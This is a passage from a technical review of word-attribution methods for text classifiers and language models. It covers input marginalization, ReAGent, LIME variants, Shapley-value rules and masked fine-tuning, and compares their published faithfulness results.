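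Harbecke argues that completeness is the one to give up. Suppose a text contains no evidence for either of two classes, and the classifier returns 0.5 for both. Completeness still requires the words' importance scores to add up to 0.5 for each class, even though no word supports either.

The objection applies to methods that divide up a whole class probability, but it is weaker against the methods as people now use them. With Integrated Gradients, a class's scores add up only to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Summed over the classes, that difference is 1 − 1 = 0, so both properties can hold together. Relevance propagation usually starts from logits, which need not add up to one.

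### The cost in forward passes

A full average needs 30,522 runs of the classifier for every token. Kim and colleagues measured how closely the scores from a shortened list of candidates match those from the full list:

| Likelihood threshold | Average candidates per token | Correlation with the full average |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3,186 | 0.9999 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 791 | 0.9999 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 171 | 0.9988 |
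| 10⁻³ | 33 | 0.9928 |

A threshold works better than a fixed number of candidates. Using the 100 most likely words gave a correlation of only 0.9823, lower than the correlation from the loosest threshold in the table, which kept an average of 33 words. A comma may have two or three plausible replacements and an adjective hundreds, so a fixed number wastes runs on implausible replacements for the comma and leaves out plausible ones for the adjective.

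For a sentence of 20 tokens, leave-one-out takes 21 runs of the classifier. Input marginalization at the recommended threshold of 10⁻⁵ takes about 15,800, plus 20 runs of BERT. A threshold of 10⁻³ would reduce the classifier runs to about 660 with little apparent loss. OLM takes at most 2,000, and fewer in practice because a program can reuse the result when a sampled word repeats. In the "glum" example, all 100 samples for the final full stop were full stops. Scoring a pair of tokens means combining every candidate for one position with every candidate for the other, so 791 candidates for each position require about 626,000 runs.

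### The original evidence

Kim and colleagues tested input marginalization on SST-2 with three classifiers, including a fine-tuned BERT. Their main measure was a variant of the deletion test that replaces the highest-scored tokens with words sampled from BERT's guesses instead of removing them. It stops after a fifth of the tokens because BERT's guesses become less reliable as more of the text changes. Over 700 sentences, the area under the probability curve, where lower is better, averaged 0.4972 for scores from input marginalization, 0.5284 for scores from overwriting tokens with zeros, and 0.5170 for scores from replacing them with the unknown-word token.

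The improvement is small, and the test favours input marginalization to some extent because it uses the same kind of replacement. If BERT would guess the original word again, input marginalization gives that word a low score, and replacing it in the test tends to change nothing. Pham and colleagues later re-evaluated the method with other tests and got less favourable results.

The other main result uses SST-2's labels for single words, which annotators marked as positive, negative or neutral. Over 500 explanations, neutral words had an average score of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with zeros. Words marked positive were among a sentence's ten highest scores 72% of the time with input marginalization and 64% with zeros. Kim and colleagues treat both results as evidence of faithfulness, but the labels record what people think of the words, so they are better evidence of plausibility.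 The lower score for neutral words may also partly reflect scale, because an average that includes the original word makes most scores smaller.

Kim and colleagues left [MASK] out of their comparison as a fixed replacement because of the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still replaces words with a mask symbol, turning "He is a green hand" into "He is a [MASK] hand", and claims that this introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts. That surely depends on how often the model saw such a symbol in training, so the claim needs checking for each model.

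### The scores depend on the language model too

Kim and colleagues also varied the source of the guesses while keeping the classifier the same. When every vocabulary word was equally likely, the scores were not informative. Weighting words by their frequency in the training data gave slightly better but still misleading scores. With pretrained BERT, the important words scored high, but so did "film" and "movie". After two more epochs of masked prediction on SST-2, the score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321.

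They consider the last set of scores the most reasonable, since neither word expresses an opinion. But the classifier had not changed, so it still used "movie" the same way as before. Only BERT had changed. It had presumably learned that sentences in this dataset are about films, which made it more likely to guess those words. Classifiers do sometimes treat "movie" as evidence, like the one that classified "Really good movie" as negative. For such a classifier, the better language model could produce the more misleading explanation.

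The model's guesses can also differ systematically from the task's data. Harbecke tested this on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. BERT learned mostly from acceptable sentences, so its replacements tend to repair mistakes. In "The person confessed responsible," replacing "confessed" with "was" makes the sentence acceptable, and "confessed" gets a high score. In "This teacher is a genius," the replacements also produce acceptable sentences, and no word scores above 0.056.

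Among sentences that the classifier labelled correctly and with high confidence, the average word scored 0.275 in unacceptable sentences and 0.038 in acceptable ones. Deletion has the opposite bias, because it makes acceptable sentences ungrammatical. Harbecke cautions that the two classes need not get similar scores, since there are many more ways to be ungrammatical than to be grammatical. Acceptability depends on the whole sentence, so one wrong word can spoil it. Even so, OLM gives almost no information about why the classifier judged a sentence acceptable.

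A third limitation is that each replacement must fit exactly one gap. A verb often determines the preposition after it, so masking only the verb leaves a preposition that rules out most other verbs. Harbecke suggests re-encoding the whole sentence without the word's information, but he does not try it.

### From classifiers to generative models

Models that generate text predict one token after another, and any of those predictions may need explaining. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) adapted the replacement idea to these models. In one of its examples, the text mentions a flight that landed in Japan, digresses to a dream about a grandmother, and ends with "I was staying in the capital". The aim is to find which earlier words led the model to continue with "Tokyo".

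ReAGent starts with random scores. In each step, it picks 30% of the earlier tokens at random, replaces them with RoBERTa's predictions and records Δp, the drop in the probability of the target word. It then adds logit((1 + Δp)/2) to the score of every replaced token and subtracts the same amount from the score of every other token. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a drop of 0.5 adds 1.1 and a drop of zero adds zero. ReAGent stops when the model still ranks the target word among its top three after RoBERTa has replaced the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens. A softmax then makes all the scores positive and scales them to add up to one, so unlike OLM, ReAGent cannot show that a word counted against the prediction.

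Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. Their main test sets random entries of the token embeddings to zero, more for tokens with high scores, and measures how far the model's predictions shift. On a logarithmic scale where random scores get 0, ReAGent scored 5.40 on texts like the one about Japan, and Integrated Gradients came second with 1.87. On Wikipedia biographies, ReAGent's 1.98 was barely higher than the 1.91 for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered versions of the text.

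This comparison omitted plain leave-one-out, the obvious method to compare against. *Noiser* (2025) included it in a later comparison of methods for generative models, which removed the lowest-scored tokens one by one until a second model could no longer recover the original output. Leave-one-out scores allowed the most tokens to be removed.

A test in ReAGent's own appendix casts more doubt on the case for natural replacements. Zhao and Shan replaced RoBERTa's predictions with random vocabulary words. On the embedding test, the random words did better for all six models, for example 5.58 against 2.27 for the smallest GPT-2 model. On a companion test of sufficiency, they did better for four of the six. RoBERTa's predictions clearly improved speed, since the procedure needed 9 to 35 times as many steps with random words before it stopped.

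These results show that ReAGent's advantage over the other methods need not come from the naturalness of its replacements, but they don't establish whether it does. Using more steps also gives more measurements to average, which could improve the scores by itself. And a test that sets embedding entries to zero creates unnatural inputs, so it may favor scores that come from unnatural inputs.

Later work has changed where the replacements come from. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) has GPT-4o mini write a neutral, grammatical substitute for each part of the prompt being excluded. This avoids averaging over hundreds of guesses, and the original word does not return just because the context makes it predictable. However, someone has to decide what counts as neutral, which the paper concedes is ambiguous. It also offers a version that uses antonyms.

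Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, remove the second model altogether and use the explained model's own probabilities. Their score for a prompt token is

aᵢ = log[ P(r | p) / Σᵥ q(v) · P(r | p with v in place of pᵢ) ]

where p is the prompt and r is the model's response. This closely resembles input marginalization, with a ratio of probabilities in place of a difference in log-odds. The difficulty is q(v), because a generative model predicts each token only from the text before it. Shilpika and colleagues solve this with Bayes' rule:

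q(v) ∝ P(v | text before) · P(text after | text before, v)

In "No reason to watch it.", the weight of "watch" is its probability after "No reason to", multiplied by the probability of "it." after "No reason to watch". The program calculates this weight for every token in the vocabulary, in place of "watch", and divides each weight by the total. The method has no settings to tune, but it takes so much computation that Shilpika and colleagues report it in GPU hours. To reduce the computation, they propose keeping only the most likely candidates, much as Kim and colleagues did in 2020.

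In the researchers' tests, the method was usually the best or close to the best of six methods, including ReAGent and leave-one-out, but they used only seven prompts, which is weak evidence for a ranking. One case shows a practical use. A small Llama model had answered a question about a spacecraft rather incoherently, and the second half of the word "Passage" in the prompt had a negative score. The most likely replacement for that half was the ending of "Sentence". When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the answer became more coherent.

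They also compute the entropy of q(v), which is low when the context leaves few candidates and high when it leaves many. This helps with the problem of "best" in "one of the best films of the year". When a score is near zero and entropy is low, the word is easy to predict from its context, so the score cannot show whether the model used the word. If entropy is high instead, many different words could have stood there and the response would have been about as likely on average.

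## Are natural replacements more faithful than deletion?

Kim and colleagues compared input marginalization only with replacing a word with one of two fixed tokens, the padding token or the unknown-word token. They did not test the simplest option, deleting the word and closing the gap. Pham and colleagues did, and found no evidence that replacing words with BERT's predictions explains a classifier better than deleting them.

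Pham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three tasks. SST-2 is a film-review task with about 20 tokens per text. e-SNLI is a natural language inference task with about 24 tokens per pair of sentences. In MultiRC, the classifier reads a paragraph, a question and a proposed answer, about 299 tokens in all, and judges whether the answer is correct. The classifiers were right 92.7% of the time on SST-2, 90.9% on e-SNLI and 69.1% on MultiRC. The researchers used six measures, though not all on every dataset.

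To save time, they averaged over BERT's ten most likely words instead of every word above the recommended threshold. The resulting scores correlated at only 0.72 with those of the full method. But on the test that Kim and colleagues used, the shortcut's result was 0.4922, close to the published 0.4972, so it is probably good enough for comparing methods.

### The test picks the winner

Pham and colleagues ran both the plain deletion test and the variant by Kim and colleagues, which replaces tokens instead of deleting them. Lower is better:

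| Dataset and test | Input marginalization | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Leave-one-out with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, deleting | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| SST-2, replacing | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| e-SNLI, deleting | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |
| e-SNLI, replacing | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |

Input marginalization ranks last in every test that deletes words and first in every test that replaces them. On SST-2, leave-one-out ranks first under deletion and last under replacement. The two methods also switched order on SST-2 when the replacements came from RoBERTa.

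Leave-one-out has an advantage in the first step of the deletion test because its top-ranked token is by definition the one whose deletion lowers the class probability most. No other ranking can do better at that step, whatever the classifier relies on. A 20-token sentence allows only four steps, so the first one strongly influences the result. Input marginalization has a similar advantage when the test replaces words.

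Pham and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and tests that add words back have the same bias in principle. These tests can still show that a ranking is no better than chance, but they aren't a fair way to compare two methods when one of them in effect ranks words by what the test measures.

### Retraining on the words that remain

Remove-and-retrain, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to avoid unfamiliar inputs by training a new classifier on the damaged texts. Pham and colleagues scored the tokens of every SST-2 text, removed the highest-scored 10%, 20% or 30% from both the training and the test texts, and trained five new classifiers each time. If the scores picked out the right words, the new classifiers should do badly. In a second version, BERT's guesses took the place of the removed words. The table gives average accuracy in percent, where lower is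 better:

| Words removed | Leave-one-out | Input marginalization | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, deleted | 74.59 | 76.22 | 89.22 |
| 20%, deleted | 68.94 | 70.07 | 87.75 |
| 30%, deleted | 67.89 | 66.54 | 85.62 |
| 10%, replaced | 76.79 | 77.36 | 89.38 |
| 20%, replaced | 71.95 | 71.56 | 88.23 |
| 30%, replaced | 67.62 | 67.68 | 85.21 |

Both methods are far better than a random choice, and they perform about equally well. Only the first difference between them is statistically significant (p = 0.037). In six independent comparisons of equally good methods, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 26%, so even this difference is weak evidence that one method is better.

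Retraining also measures something slightly different from faithfulness. Suppose a classifier relies only on "tedious" in reviews that call a film both "dull" and "tedious". Once "tedious" is removed, a new classifier can learn to use "dull" and lose no accuracy, even though an explanation that picked "tedious" was right about the original classifier. Retraining shows whether the removed words held information about the label that the remaining text lacks. Two methods could find such words equally well and still differ on which ones a particular classifier used.

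### Human highlights and random weights

Pham and colleagues also compared the scores with words that people marked. They ignored negative scores and highlighted tokens that scored above a threshold, using the best threshold for each method. The F1 score below combines precision, the share of highlighted tokens that people marked, with recall, the share of marked tokens that the method highlighted. For e-SNLI, the table counts only tokens that at least three annotators marked.

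| Dataset | F1, input marginalization | F1, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.519 | 0.534 |
| e-SNLI | 0.457 | 0.521 |
| MultiRC | 0.093 | 0.232 |

Leave-one-out did better on all three, though input marginalization had higher precision on SST (0.513 against 0.476). The large gap on MultiRC needs some caution because its annotators marked whole sentences, so a method that picks out one decisive word per sentence gets poor recall. Input marginalization highlighted 6% of the tokens, the annotators 16% and leave-one-out 27%. Agreement with people is also evidence only of plausibility.

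The weight-randomization test addresses faithfulness more directly. An explanation of a particular classifier should change when the classifier does. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that many attribution methods produce nearly the same explanations after such a change. Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of the final classification layer with random ones and scored the same texts again. On SST-2, 62% of the scores from input marginalization changed sign, compared with 71% for leave-one-out. On e-SNLI, the figures were 50% and 56%.

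They read higher percentages as better, which isn't quite right for signs. If positive and negative scores were equally common and the new signs were unrelated to the old ones, half of the signs would change, and 71% is further from half than 62% is. The sizes of the changes are more convincing. On e-SNLI, both methods' scores had an average size of 0.15, but the average change was 0.16 for input marginalization and 0.26 for leave-one-out. The scores from input marginalization evidently depend partly on something other than the classifier.

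### The blind spot for predictable words

BERT's top prediction for a hidden word was the original word 49% of the time on SST, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC. In those cases, BERT gave the original word an average likelihood of 0.81 to 0.86. Much of the average in input marginalization therefore comes from the unchanged text.

For scores in probabilities, a short derivation shows how much this matters. Let q be the likelihood of the original word, and let r be the average class probability over all the other candidates, weighted by their likelihoods. The average over all candidates is then

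m = q · f(x) + (1 − q) · r

and the attribution score is

a = f(x) − m = (1 − q) · [f(x) − r]

The bracket is a difference between two probabilities, so its absolute value is at most 1, and the absolute value of the score is at most 1 − q.

One e-SNLI example pairs "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" with a contradicting sentence, "A group of people prepare cars for racing". BERT gives "hot" a likelihood of 0.9997, so "hot" can score at most 0.0003, even if replacing it with any other word would reverse the classifier's decision. "Air" can score at most 0.012 and "balloons" at most 0.037. Each word is nearly certain given the other two, so all three score low even though they name what the people are preparing. Pham and colleagues add that a perfect language model would not help, since the limit falls the more often the model is right.

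The limit applies exactly to OLM, which subtracts probabilities. Pham and colleagues apply it to input marginalization too, and give 0.19 as the typical limit for a word with a likelihood of 0.81. But input marginalization subtracts log-odds, and there the limit fails. The paper does not make the following calculation. Suppose that the original word has a likelihood of 0.98 and that every alternative brings the class probability down to zero:

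| Original class probability | Score in probabilities | Score in log-odds (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.06 |
| 0.88 | 0.018 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 1.60 |
| 0.9999 | 0.020 | 7.68 |

In the last row, the average falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9799, but the odds fall from about 9,999 to 1 to about 49 to 1, a drop of 7.7 on the logarithmic scale. Such confidence is not unusual for a fine-tuned BERT. Pham and colleagues print individual scores for five sentences, and two of those sentences have an output above 0.999.

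The paper reports its scores on inconsistent scales. Its formula for input marginalization uses log-odds, it states that all the leave-one-out scores are in log-odds, and its example heat-maps show scores as high as 11.7. Elsewhere, it places all scores between −1 and 1 and reports average sizes of at most 0.22, so the researchers presumably rescaled them at some point. The limit of 0.19 holds only for differences in probability. With log-odds and an output probability of 0.9999, a word with a likelihood of 0.81 could score up to 11.2.

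So the flaw is not as absolute as the paper claims, but a predictable word is still at a large disadvantage, even in log-odds. The figure of 7.7 holds only if every alternative reverses the decision. For "hot", the maximum at the same confidence would be only 2.0, and few replacements for "hot" are likely to turn a contradiction into something else.

The handicap also depends on the classifier's confidence. A classifier with a new random layer will usually return probabilities far below 0.9999, so the top rows of the table apply and predictable words score close to zero. This probably explains why "hot" and "air" keep their near-zero scores through three different randomizations in one of the paper's illustrations.

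One possible remedy is to leave the original word out of the average, so that the score becomes f(x) − r. Pham and colleagues reject this because the other words together have almost no likelihood and would produce the unnatural text that the method was meant to avoid. Their objection seems weak for some words. "Compressed", BERT's second guess for "hot", has a likelihood of 0.0001, yet "compressed air balloons" is a grammatical phrase that a classifier should be able to handle. The objection is stronger for the "of" in "in front of", where BERT's next guesses are "to" and "with". A replacement may have a low likelihood because the original word is far more likely or because the replacement is ungrammatical, and the average does not distinguish between these cases.

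### True to the model or true to the data

Harbecke defends the low scores of predictable words by defining a word's score as what it adds to its context. On that definition, "hot" should score zero, because it can be predicted from "air balloons for takeoff". This defence resembles one side of an older dispute about Shapley values.

An input's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that input is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time, starting with none. This requires a rule for filling in the inputs not yet revealed. A conditional rule uses values that fit the known inputs, while an interventional rule uses values from the data as a whole, whether or not they fit. Input marginalization is conditional, since BERT's guesses depend on the rest of the sentence.

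Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, object to the conditional rule with a small example. A function has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and both are 1 in half of the cases. When explaining a case where both are 1, the expected output is 0.5 before either input is known. Under the conditional rule, learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is also 1, which raises the expected output to 1. So x₂ adds 0.5 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.25, even though the function ignores x₂.

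Taking away one input at a time, as input marginalization does, leads to a different error. If x₁ is hidden and x₂ is known, the conditional rule restores x₁ exactly, the output does not change and x₁ scores zero. The table adds these scores to the Shapley values:

| Method | x₁ (used) | x₂ (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value, interventional | 0.50 | 0 |
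| One input removed, conditional | 0 | 0 |
| One input removed, interventional | 0.50 | 0 |

A phrase such as "stepping stone" comes close to this case. In one SST review, BERT assigned a likelihood of 0.979 to "stepping" and 0.976 to "stone". If a classifier responded only to "stepping", the conditional Shapley value would divide the credit between the two words, while input marginalization would give almost none to either.

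Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional rule on causal grounds. They distinguish the properties of a real object from the numbers the algorithm takes as inputs. The properties may influence one another or share a cause, but only the inputs determine the output. Changing one input leaves the others as they were, so the replacements should not depend on the remaining inputs. The widely used software SHAP computes interventional values as an approximation to conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues consider the interventional values correct and attempts to "improve" the approximation a mistake.

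Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model for predicting default responds to, so the explanation should be true to the model. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced the top-ranked features with their averages across all applicants. This reduced the predicted risk far more when they used interventional rather than observational Shapley values.

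The result was nearly certain in advance because the test uses the same operation as one of the two methods. For a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is how much the output changes when the feature is set to the average. The deletion test overlaps with leave-one-out in the same way.

In their other, more informative main example, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional values spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. Someone looking for genes to study wants an explanation that is true to the data and cares little about which gene the model picked. Chen and colleagues still think explanations that are true to the model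 are best for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself.

Both rules have problems. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the conditional rule requires an additional model of how the inputs relate, while the interventional rule feeds the model being explained inputs unlike its training data. Researchers still disagree about which rule to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management because interventional ones can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. A third proposal keeps the interventional aim but allows only realistic combinations of inputs.

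For text classifiers, the dispute gives only limited support to the defence of input marginalization. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on "Spielberg" is asking about the model. Input marginalization also lacks the main advantage of conditional Shapley values, which spread credit among related words, whereas input marginalization gives little credit to either word in a pair like "stepping stone".

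Chen and colleagues note that the two rules agree when the inputs are independent, and suggest looking for inputs that are closer to independent. In text, this is a reason to score phrases rather than single words, because "hot air balloons" depends much less on the words around it than "hot" does on "air balloons". Pham and colleagues similarly suspect that input marginalization would be more useful for phrases than for single words.

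### When many words go at once

The original argument for natural replacements was that deletion produces text the classifier can't handle. Pham and colleagues checked how much damage deletion does to accuracy. Their third row uses LIME, a method that removes many words at a time:

| Change to the text | Fall in accuracy, SST | Fall in accuracy, e-SNLI | Fall in accuracy, MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
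| One token deleted | 3.5 points | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.2 points | 4.9 points | 0.2 points |
| LIME's samples | 16.4 points | 25.7 points | 17.9 points |

Deleting one token rarely changes the label, so there is little for natural replacements to fix. But accuracy is a coarse measure. Attribution scores depend on changes in probability, which can be misleading even when the label stays the same, as with the comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." The small drops in accuracy therefore weaken the case for replacements, but unnatural text may still distort individual scores.

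LIME dates from 2016 and needs only the classifier's outputs. Following the general outline in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), the procedure for text is roughly this:

1. Draw a random list z of ones and zeros, one for each word, and delete the words marked with a zero. For "No reason to watch it.", one such list might leave "No to watch."
2. Record the classifier's probability for the shortened text, and give the sample a weight π(z) that is larger the more it resembles the original.
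3. After many samples, find the coefficients w that minimize Σ π(z) · [f(z) − w · z]², where f(z) is the recorded probability and w · z adds up the coefficients of the words that remain.
4. Use the coefficient of each word as its attribution score.

LIME deletes half the words on average, so most of its samples are badly broken text. Part of the fall in accuracy must come from the loss of evidence, since even a perfect reader would often misjudge a review with half its words missing. But if unnatural input causes problems for any method, it should cause them for LIME.

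Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill each gap in LIME's samples with the most likely word, taking 1,000 samples per text. This method, LIME-BERT, gave lower accuracy than plain LIME in all nine remove-and-retrain comparisons, by 0.1 to 6.6 points. It did not agree better with people. Its F1 score on SST was 0.557, against 0.568 for plain LIME, and further training BERT on film reviews did not raise it.

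LIME-BERT's improvement over LIME also looks smaller when compared with leave-one-out. With 30% of the words deleted, the retrained classifiers reached 77.5% accuracy for LIME, 70.8% for LIME-BERT and 67.9% for leave-one-out. When the removed words were replaced instead, LIME-BERT did better than leave-one-out at 10% and 20% but worse at 30%. Natural replacements reduced some of the damage LIME does to the text, but they did not clearly make LIME better than leave-one-out, which is much simpler.

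One result suggests that remove-and-retrain also has problems. For plain LIME, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.5% when the share of deleted words increased from 20% to 30%. Deleting more words should not improve accuracy unless the pattern of deletions itself reveals something about the label.

### Generating whole neighbouring texts

Later methods keep LIME's simple model but replace the broken samples with neighbouring texts (complete texts similar to the original). Some generate these with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a short vector and reconstructs the text from it. Small changes to the vector produce new texts. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024) object in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing* that this uses one opaque network to explain another.

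Their own method, XPROB, generates texts without a neural network. It picks similar real reviews that the classifier assigns to the opposite class and inserts words from the original review one at a time. It uses word counts from a collection of reviews to decide where each word fits best. The predicted class gradually changes as words are added, so the samples lie close to the classifier's decision boundary. The results are not always fluent. For "the desserts were very bland.", the generated neighbours included "the were very excellent desserts."

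Cai and colleagues tested the explanations by masking the words that supported the class and inserting words that counted against it. For a BERT classifier of Amazon reviews, this lowered confidence by an average of 0.58 with XPROB's explanations and 0.35 with LIME's. XPROAX, the best of the autoencoder methods, also lowered it by 0.58 but took about nine seconds per text, compared with one second for XPROB.

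The comparison with LIME is unfair because XPROB can suggest words that are not in the original text, such as "delicious" for the bland desserts, while LIME scores only words that are. The test then inserts these words, and putting "delicious" into a complaint will raise its rating. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this helps XPROB, but note that two autoencoder methods with the same advantage did much worse, so using outside words is not enough to do well on the test.

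In a more revealing test, they ran XPROAX on a second Amazon classifier, using two autoencoders with the same structure but different training objectives. In the largest version, confidence fell by 0.57 with one autoencoder and by 0.33 with the other, compared with 0.34 for LIME. With the weaker autoencoder, generating whole texts did no better than dropping words at random, as LIME does, even though the test favours methods that can add words.

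Large language models write more fluently, and *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses one to produce the neighbours. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) criticizes LLiMe's free paraphrases because a paraphrase can change the vocabulary, syntax and tone at once, so there is no way to tell which change affected the classifier. LIME-LLM instead masks particular words, leaves the others unchanged, and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill the gaps. Each explanation uses 20 samples. Claude must choose words that preserve the predicted class in half of them, and words that push the text towards a different class in the other half.

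Mihaila and colleagues evaluated the scores only against human highlights, on 50 texts from each of three datasets. HateXplain contains hateful and offensive posts, and the CoLA sentences were all unacceptable ones. The measure is the chance that a token people highlighted scores higher than one they did not, so random scores would get 0.5:

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
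| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM reportedly improves on LIME by 34% to 135%. The largest gain is on CoLA, where LIME's 0.255 is far below chance. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745, higher than any method in the table. If broken text only made LIME's scores noisy, its result should be close to 0.5. A result this low suggests a systematic effect, such as scores with the wrong sign, and the comparison can't be taken at face value until someone explains it.

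LIME-LLM's design also makes agreement with people likely for reasons unrelated to the classifier. When the goal is to change the class, the method tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and doesn't allow the language model to fill the gap with a synonym. The simple model then learns that the class changes when those words disappear, which partly reflects the method's choice of words to mask and the opposites the language model supplies. With GPT-4.1 filling the gaps instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the SST-2 figure falls from 0.681 to 0.578, well below Integrated Gradients, although the classifier is the same.

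## Can a classifier be trained so that masking is a fair test?

When a classifier's output falls after some words are removed, either the classifier relied on those words or the damaged text confused it. Remove-and-retrain avoids this ambiguity only by testing a different classifier from the one that needs explaining. Later researchers instead trained a single classifier to handle incomplete texts from the start, so that masking a word removes information without creating an unfamiliar input.

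Hase and colleagues think this dilemma is not a strong enough argument against unfamiliar inputs. For one particular trained classifier, they point out, replacing the words clearly caused the output to change. Their own objection is that people expect an attribution score to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights.

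They illustrate this with a BERT classifier trained to rate single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the word with [MASK] always produces the same input, which never appeared in the training data, so the data did not determine the classifier's output for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that two training runs produce classifiers that agree on every real word but differ on [MASK]:

| Word | Probability of positive | Score if [MASK] gets 0.9 | Score if [MASK] gets 0.1 |
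|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| dreadful | 0.02 | −0.88 | −0.08 |

"Dreadful" seems to matter about ten times as much as "wonderful" in the first classifier, and about a tenth as much in the second. The meanings of the words don't explain this difference.

### Adding incomplete texts to the training data

Hase and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Training, supplements each text in a training batch with a copy that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label. The label need not mislead the classifier, even if a review has lost the word that justified it. The classifier can detect that words are missing, and the best it can do is estimate how likely each label is given the words that remain.

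The training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with randomly chosen gaps by up to 22.9 points. The method of making the gaps (deleting tokens, inserting [MASK] or blocking attention to the tokens) also mattered much less.

For ordinary classifiers, how the gaps were filled mattered a lot. Filling them with BERT's predictions, as in input marginalization, often left accuracy more than ten points below the best alternative. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the other methods used a majority vote over ten random sets of gaps and this one used a single set. Fluent predictions can also introduce false evidence when they replace half of a text. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the view that natural replacements are the safest way to remove words.

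Counterfactual Training also changed the results of faithfulness tests. The table shows, in percentage points, sufficiency for SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, and comprehensiveness for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages. Anchors looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the predicted class when the other words change. Random search tries random sets of words and keeps the one with the best test result, and local search improves such sets by swapping words.

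| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary (lower is better) | Sufficiency, Counterfactual Training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 72.8 | 47.8 |

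The negative figures mean that the ordinary SNLI classifier was, on average, slightly more confident when it saw only a few chosen words, about two out of 24 at the strictest setting, than when it saw both sentences. Two words probably don't contain all the evidence that one sentence contradicts another. Hase and colleagues think that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find fragments that push the confidence to either extreme. Most results in the table got worse after Counterfactual Training, but the researchers consider it a mistake to prefer ordinary classifiers because they are "more easily explained".

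The ranking of the methods changed too. Anchors clearly beat LIME on sufficiency for the ordinary SNLI classifier but fell behind LIME after Counterfactual Training. A comparison of attribution methods on ordinary classifiers can therefore partly reflect how each method interacts with strange inputs.

### Masked fine-tuning, step by step

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) developed the idea further for RoBERTa. Masked language models are pretrained on text with only a few mask symbols, two or three in a 20-token sentence for BERT, whereas a deletion test may continue until it has masked every token. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use the symbol, so the model is also likely to forget what it learned about it.

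Masked fine-tuning works as follows:

1. Leave half of the texts in every training batch unchanged.
2. For each of the other texts, draw a masking rate r at random between 0 and 1.
3. Replace each token with the mask symbol with probability r, and keep the original label.
4. Decide when to stop training by testing on two copies of the validation data, one intact and one with random masks.

Drawing the masking rate uniformly between 0 and 1 makes every number of masked tokens equally likely, so a 20-token sentence is as likely to have all its tokens masked as to have three masked. Training on masked texts alone was unstable and reduced accuracy on intact texts.

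Madsen and colleagues found that their training method did not lower average accuracy on intact texts across 16 datasets compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and it raised accuracy on some. The method took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the large version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train reliably on two synthetic question-answering tasks.

The second check masks every token, which leaves the classifier only the length of the text. A reasonable classifier should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Classifiers with masked fine-tuning met this standard, while ordinary ones did worse.

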